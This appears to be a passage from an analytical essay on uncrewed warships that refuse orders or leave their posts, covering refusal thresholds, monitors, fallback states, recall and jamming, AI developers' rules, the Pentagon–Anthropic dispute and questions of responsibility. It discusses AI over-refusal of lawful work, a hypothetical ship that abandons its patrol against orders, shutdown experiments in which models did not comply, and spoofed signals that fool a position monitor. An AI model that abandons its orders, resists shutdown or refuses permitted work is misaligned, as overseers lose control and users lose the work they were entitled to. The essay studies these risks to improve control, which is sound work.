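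Such tricks fool human crews too, but crews differ. If ten crews each independently have a 20% chance of believing a false signal, the chance that all ten believe it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten ships with identical software and similar sensor readings may all make the same mistake, so the chance that all ten are fooled could be close to 20%. An enemy who finds a working trick could also use it against the whole fleet until engineers fix the fault.

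Commanders would also find it harder to plan. Suppose a governor wrongly blocks 5% of lawful attacks, and a plan needs four ships to fire. If the errors are independent, all four will fire only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. The commander could send extra ships or ask for overrides, but an override needs a working communications link, and the governor is most useful when the ship has no link.

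### Does refusing wrong orders mean refusing right ones?

Critics can argue that a warship designed to refuse wrong orders could also refuse right ones. This is true of the mechanism, but it is also true of ordinary safety devices. Many naval guns have a cut-out that prevents them from firing while the barrel points at their own ship. If the mast is between the gun and an approaching enemy boat, the cut-out blocks a lawful and urgent shot. Navies accept this because the blocked directions are few, the crew knows them in advance, and anyone can test them in port.

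So the objection can't rule out refusal in general. It does raise the question of how sure a ship should be before it refuses. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is unlawful, *H* the harm of carrying out an unlawful attack, and *C* the cost of refusing a lawful one. Refusing is the better choice on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is 100. If refusing a lawful attack only lets a supply boat escape, *C* might be 5, and the ship should refuse once the probability that the attack is unlawful exceeds about 5%. If the target is about to fire on a crewed ship, *C* might be 400, and the threshold rises to 80%. A single fixed threshold would therefore be too cautious in some situations or too permissive in others. The numbers are value judgements, which officers and lawyers would have to make before the voyage.

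Human sailors must presume that orders are lawful, which works like a high threshold for refusal. A ship with the same threshold would seldom refuse. It would refuse an order to fire on lifeboats in plain view, but it would carry out many attacks that are unlawful because of facts it can't observe.

The objection has more force against a trained model that refuses on its own general judgement. An officer can read a list of twelve constraints and work out when each would block a shot, and could use the Naval Postgraduate School's formal mission vocabulary to check the list for contradictions. But nobody can list every order that a language model might refuse. A navy that wants predictable refusals therefore has good reason to leave them to a separate governor.

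### Holding fire and leaving the station

Arkin's governor can only prevent an attack. A ship that refuses to fire can stay in place, keep tracking the target, report its reasons when the link returns, and receive a new order. If the refusal was a mistake, the commander may be able to confirm the order or use another ship. If the ship left instead, it would take its sensors and weapons with it and might sail out of radio range.

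Leaving also requires more judgement than holding fire, for which the ship only has to decide that the target is off limits. The reasoning ship that left for the sinking ferry had to believe the report, weigh the passengers' safety against its patrol, choose a destination and assume that no closer vessel could help.

Leaving can sometimes be justified, however. The law of the sea has long required ships to help people in distress when they can do so without serious danger to themselves, and a crewed warship might well leave its patrol to rescue the passengers. Designers can allow for this without giving the ship a general power to abandon missions. The ship could report the ferry and ask permission to go. The mission order could also specify in advance when the ship may go if it gets no answer, so that leaving in those cases would be following the order.

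Holding fire is not always the safe choice. If the warship is protecting a crewed tanker from an explosive drone boat, the tanker's crew could die if the warship refuses to fire. Designers might exempt shots at incoming missiles and uncrewed boats from some constraints, but the ship would then have to recognise that a boat has nobody aboard.

A ship that may refuse to open fire should still cease fire whenever an authorised person tells it to. Refusing to attack prevents harm if the order was unlawful, but continuing to fire after being told to stop can only prolong the violence. For the same reason, the ship need not be allowed to resist a recall.

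### What developers tell their models

Anthropic draws a similar distinction in the new constitution it published for its Claude language models in January 2026. The document allows Claude to decline tasks that it judges sufficiently unethical, as a "conscientious objector", even when the request comes from Anthropic. Claude may not express disagreement through deception, sabotage or resisting shutdown. Where Claude thinks it should depart from what people want, the constitution favours raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action.

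Anthropic's constitution for Claude also applies the argument about criminal commanders to AI. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and compares Claude's refusal to help them with a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so it can't simply be read as a rule for military versions.

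The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. A model should decline an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking rule, and OpenAI lists war crimes among the harms its models should never facilitate. The Model Spec also tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or enforcing laws and morality.

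Under either set of rules, a model could decline to plan an attack on a lifeboat, but neither gives it general permission to divert a warship because it disapproves of the mission. These rules describe how a model should behave, and the shutdown experiments showed that trained models do not always do what their developers specify.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier could refuse some military uses of its AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk in March, under two laws that let him exclude suppliers from military systems.

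The two limits were terms of use that Claude did not enforce. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them as purely contractual in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits by technical means. The monitoring software on Claude Gov, the version for national security users, could record a risk score for a prompt but could not block it. An officer who used the model for a prohibited purpose would have broken the contract, but the contract could not have made the model refuse.

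In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and found no evidence of malice in the record. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless relied partly on refusals to answer an agency's researchers when it upheld one of the two designations. The Pentagon had argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

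The Pentagon had also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could do so, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions that remain "trapped in amber", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

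The majority had a point about trained models, since a buyer can delete a constraint from a governor it owns but not a refusal that came from training. As Lin noted, the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. This should reveal refusals in situations the testers think of, but rare combat situations are harder to cover. One disease agency's trouble with a commercial model is weak evidence about how often a specialised military model would refuse.

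In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas expressed concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He was also concerned that unconstrained models might hallucinate targets (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). He left the choice between these risks to the president and the defense secretary, so the court did not decide whether a military model should be able to refuse an order.

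Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversion and deception and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. Lin had already struck down the other designation in August, under a law with a narrower definition of risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

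## Keeping command of a ship that is out of reach

Courts and contracts can settle who may set a warship's limits, but they can't turn back a ship that is already sailing away. For that, navies and shipping regulators use ordinary safety engineering: locks, simple backup controllers, limits on where a ship can go and what it can fire, and trials. Much of it works regardless of why the ship is leaving, so it can stop some departures that nobody foresaw.

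### Locks and switches

An interlock prevents a machine from doing something until a separate condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, won't run with its door open. The GARC that capsized its towboat in June 2025 had an interlock in its software, but one mistaken message from the dock disabled the interlock. According to the passage from Manson's book posted on Isegoria, the programme added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats prominently display their current mode.

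A radio message can change a software setting but can't press a button, so two things must now go wrong before autonomy mode comes on during a tow. If someone sends the wrong command on one tow in 500 and leaves the button in the wrong position on one in 200, and the mistakes are independent, both happen on one tow in 100,000. Tired people may make both mistakes on the same day, so the real risk would be higher. If the button fails, a towboat captain who sees the mode change on the display has a chance to release the line.

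Both measures protect people near the ship at the start of a voyage and can stop it from setting off by accident. They can't stop it from leaving its patrol on the tenth day, because once it is a hundred miles out with autonomy mode on, nobody can reach the button or read the display.

### A monitor that can take the helm

Engineers can add a small monitor to the ship on a separate computer. The main software, which may contain trained models, still plans the route, while the monitor checks whether the ship is about to cross a limit. If it is, the monitor cuts off the planner and gives control of the rudder and engine to a basic controller that does something safe, such as stopping. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the basic controller and the switch that transfers control. They can write these to be easy to check, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent them from verifying these parts.

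Suppose the invented warship must stay within 2 nautical miles of a point. At 20 knots it needs 0.30 miles to stop. Its measured position may be wrong by 0.05 miles, and the monitor may take 10 seconds to act, during which the ship covers 0.06 miles. The monitor must therefore take over at:

2 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 1.59 miles

It does so whether a hostile boat is pushing the ship off its post, the planner has calculated a higher score for going elsewhere, or a language model has output a plan to help a sinking ferry.

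False position data would defeat a monitor that checks whether the ship has left its post. If an enemy broadcasts counterfeit GPS signals that make the ship appear to drift east at one knot, the ship will steer west at one knot to compensate. After a day it will be 24 nautical miles west of its post, and the monitor will have recorded no movement. Comparing GPS with radar bearings on a coastline would reveal the error, but only if a coastline is in range.

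The fallback can also be dangerous. Stopping might leave the ship in front of a tanker, so the basic controller needs some collision avoidance, which makes it harder to verify. A ship with its engines off drifts, and a two-knot current would carry it from the centre of its area to the edge in an hour. Finally, a monitor can enforce only limits that the ship can measure, so it can't keep the ship from firing on a hospital ship that the sensors have misidentified.

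Cargo ships now have international guidance on such fallbacks. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which covers autonomous and remotely operated ships. Under the code, each ship should have an "operational envelope" that describes its capabilities and limits, including its operating area, the weather it can handle and its radio coverage. A ship that can't stay within its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance and that can be tested. People should also be able to override the navigation software immediately, by simple means that don't depend on that software.

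Under the Code, the ship must also have a human master, and its software should not be able to use a modified voyage plan until the master approves it. With that rule in place, the reasoning ship could have proposed going to the ferry but could not have changed its voyage plan without the master's approval.

### Limits on area, fuel and weapons

A monitor can enforce a boundary on the chart, but a limit on fuel needs no software. An attack boat with fuel for 150 miles can't motor 500 miles away. The limit is weaker for a patrol ship, because it could use the fuel for a long patrol to leave instead. A ship that can patrol for 30 days at 4 knots could sail 30 × 24 × 4 = 2,880 miles in a straight line. Going faster would shorten that distance, because the fuel a ship burns per mile rises roughly with the square of its speed. At 12 knots, the same fuel would take it only about 2,880 / 9 = 320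 miles.

Limits on weapons make a ship's departure from its post less dangerous but don't prevent it. A navy can load fewer missiles, require a remote operator to fire them, or lock them whenever the ship is outside its assigned area. The lock gives an enemy a reason to lure the ship out of that area to disarm it.

None of this prevents capture. Panter and Falcone warn that an enemy who seizes a broken-down uncrewed vessel could use it to get into the fleet's networks. They conclude that such vessels must stay close enough to crewed ships for sailors to repair, recover or scuttle them. But a vessel that transmits to nearby ships can reveal those ships' positions, so it must not stay too close.

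### Trials at sea

Engineers usually test in stages, first in simulation, then in sheltered water with escort boats, and only later far from help. Each stage should reveal faults while people can still step in. Similarly, under the IMO's code, the authorities can issue a provisional certificate for full-scale trials once a ship's individual systems have passed their tests. The certificate is valid only for a specified period and area.

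Trials carry their own risks, since both the June accident and the July collision happened during Navy tests. According to Reuters, the Navy meant the July test to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. To find faults, the Navy would need to test the boats in the conditions where they are most likely to fail.

Short trials also miss failures that develop slowly. Panter and Falcone report that in 2021 the Office of Naval Research sought a power system that could run for more than 4,000 hours, about 167 days, without scheduled maintenance. A week's trial covers about 4% of that time. If a cooling pump tends to clog after three months and the heat then disrupts the computers, the Navy may not find out until a ship is deployed. Testers can also jam a ship's radio, but they can only test the kinds of jamming they anticipate.

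### Stop, return or continue

Designers also have to decide what a ship should do when it loses its communications link. Nobody can correct that decision during the outage, and an enemy with a jammer can choose when to cut the link.

| Default | When it works well | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The outage is short and the water is crowded | A stationary ship to sink or board |
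| Return | The ship's own radio has failed | An empty post, and a ship on a predictable route home |
| Continue | The task is short and circumstances are unlikely to change | A ship that can't receive a correction or a ceasefire |

The gain from jamming a ship that continues is less obvious. Suppose the enemy knows that the ship will attack a pier at dawn. It can moor a ferry full of civilians there and jam the radio, so the commander can't call off the attack, and then broadcast pictures of the result. (Using civilians as a shield is a crime, but the navy would still have killed them.)

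A delay makes all three defaults harder to exploit. If the ship leaves after 12 hours of silence rather than one, the enemy must jam it for 12 hours, which gives the navy more time to locate the jammer by its transmissions. Designers can also choose separate defaults for steering and firing. A ship that keeps patrolling but locks its weapons can't carry out an attack that the commander would have cancelled. It also can't defend itself, so this combination suits a surveillance ship better than one guarding a convoy.

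Another method is to vary the default across the fleet and keep each ship's setting secret. Suppose the enemy gains 10 points for each post it clears but loses 30 by jamming ten ships, because the navy will probably find and destroy the jammer. If all ten ships return when jammed, the enemy gains 100 points and will jam them. If only two return, it gains 20, which is less than it loses, so jamming isn't worthwhile. But in an ordinary outage, the other eight ships will stay out even if the commander wants them back.

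An enemy that can't jam a ship's communications may try to forge a recall. Under the IMO's code, a ship's connection should ensure that messages come from authorised sources. If intruders take over the control centre, a separate mechanism should cut it off, and the ship should wait in a fallback state or be handed over to another control location. Authentication can also block a genuine recall. Panter and Falcone note that secure links rely on encryption keys that change regularly, and that if a new key fails to load on an uncrewed ship, people have to fix the problem remotely. Until they do, the ship may reject its own commander's orders, which would look to the commander like defiance.

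### A ship that nobody can recall

A navy might even want a ship that ignores recall orders. In the 1960s the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how a side in a conflict can gain by visibly giving up its options.

Suppose an uncrewed warship blocks a channel and an enemy convoy approaches. If the convoy turns back, neither side gains or loses anything. If the convoy keeps coming and the ship stays, they fight and each side loses 100 points. If the navy recalls the ship to avoid the fight, it loses 10 points and the enemy gains 10. With the convoy close, the navy would rather lose 10 points than 100, so it will recall the ship. The enemy can work this out, so it sends the convoy. But if the enemy knows that nobody can recall the ship, it expects to lose 100 points by sending the convoy, so it keeps the convoy at home.

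This works only if the enemy believes it. Let *p* be the probability that the convoy comes anyway, through disbelief or a mistake. The navy then loses 100*p* points on average with the ship that nobody can recall, compared with 10 with the ordinary ship, so the first ship is the better choice only if *p* is below 10%. The enemy has reason to be skeptical, because it can't inspect the software and the navy has an obvious motive to keep a secret recall code.

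The lack of a crew also weakens the signal. Panter and Falcone mention research suggesting that uncrewed aircraft can help states avoid escalation, since losing a drone is less serious than losing lives. An enemy might therefore sink the ship from a distance and expect little retaliation. A crewed ship in the channel would be a more convincing threat, so the case for an uncrewed ship that can't be recalled is fairly weak.

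### The rules on command

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive is also meant to prevent unintended engagements. The 2012 edition's definition of such engagements, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*, covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. A warship that disobeys by sailing away without firing falls outside that definition.

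CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week later the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision that shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he described the 2023 edition as ensuring that weapons operate within geographic limits, allow people to terminate their use and withstand enemy manipulation. An armed ship that nobody could recall would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to terminate its use. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel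 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate bill and a sparser House version, but calls their path to final passage uncertain.

The IMO's Code for autonomous ships doesn't apply to warships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 for large cargo ships that trade internationally. IMO (2026) announced that it would remain voluntary for at least two years, as a step towards making it mandatory. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the Code's requirement for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of an autonomous ship. The adopted text still has both. In practice, it lets software steer but not take charge, because crew and remote operators must always be ready to take over functions that the Code defines as running without human intervention.

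Warships fall under the law of the sea, which raises a more basic problem. Article 29 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship by four features:

- It belongs to a state's armed forces.
- It carries the external marks of warships of its nationality.
- A commissioned officer commands it.
- Its crew is under military discipline.

An uncrewed vessel can easily have the first two. It has the others only if an officer ashore counts as its commander and remote operators count as its crew. Supporters of this reading can argue that the definition concerns military control, which a radio link can provide. Critics can reply that the text requires a ship to be "manned", and that in 1982 this meant having people aboard. Warship status matters because, on the traditional view, only warships may carry out attacks at sea.

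A lost link makes the supporter's case harder, because the commander of an uncrewed ship can then act only through orders given in advance, while a crewed warship that loses radio contact still has its commander aboard. The convention treats acts of piracy by a warship whose crew has mutinied like those of a private ship. It has no similar rule for a warship whose software has taken it off its mission.

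### Who answers for a ship that leaves

These rules assume that some person is in charge. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that if weapons become autonomous enough, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible for what they do. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

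1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for a highly autonomous weapon, because it makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't either, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. Nor can the weapon, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
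5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but are too young to be held responsible. He acknowledged that existing weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. He also recognised that an army could simply blame the commander, but thought this would sometimes punish officers for things they could not control.

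*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) draws the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, armed abducted children, and the paper holds him and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, and the user's partial independence doesn't excuse the person who supplied it. The paper argues that the same applies to people who deploy a nearly autonomous robot.

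Simpson and Müller then divide responsibility as engineers do for a bridge. A public authority sets how reliable the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers respect its weight limit. If it collapses, one of them has usually failed. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that met a reasonable standard, perhaps nobody is to blame. Likewise, robots that meet their required standard might kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this smaller gap in responsibility only if the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that risk is as low as the technology allows.

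Both arguments are about killing, so they apply only indirectly to a ship that leaves its post. If the ship abandons a tanker and an enemy sinks the tanker, the enemy is responsible for any deaths, though somebody may still have to answer for failing to protect it. Sparrow's question applies more directly if the departing ship runs down a fishing boat.

It is fairly clear who was responsible for the ship that left when an antenna broke ashore. A designer chose the sixty-minute limit without considering a fault ashore, and someone approved the routine. That ship had far less autonomy than Sparrow had in mind. The reasoning ship that left for the ferry is closer to his case, since nobody chose that response and it went against the ship's orders. Simpson and Müller would ask who sent the ship out, how reliable it had to be and whether it met that standard.

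Such a standard might allow one unjustified departure per 1,000 days of patrol. Thirty ships on patrol all year would log 10,950 days, so the fleet could have about 11 such departures a year and still meet the standard. A single departure would then be weak evidence that anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller make the same point about a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. If the fleet had 40 departures, investigators would have good reason to look for a careless engineer, an officer who used the ships outside their limits, or a regulator who approved them too easily. Simpson and Müller separate responsibility for harm from blame, so even with 11 departures the navy might owe compensation to anyone the ships harmed.

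Their reply is convincing for ships that run on written rules and have known failure rates. It is harder to apply to a trained model, because the rates in the shutdown experiments varied widely with the task and the wording of the order. Without an estimate of how often a model will abandon its post in combat, nobody can say whether it meets a standard. Simpson and Müller could answer that deploying it would then be negligent, which identifies someone to blame. Sparrow could still object that negligence is a lesser wrong than murder, and that no person would have decided to kill the victims of a massacre.

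Governments could require compensation without establishing who was to blame. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that one state, while urging caution over the new code, raised the possibility of strict liability for the more autonomous ships. Under strict liability, an owner pays for the harm a ship causes even if nobody was at fault. A navy that accepted the same rule would have to pay for the fishing boat even if investigators never found out why its warship left.
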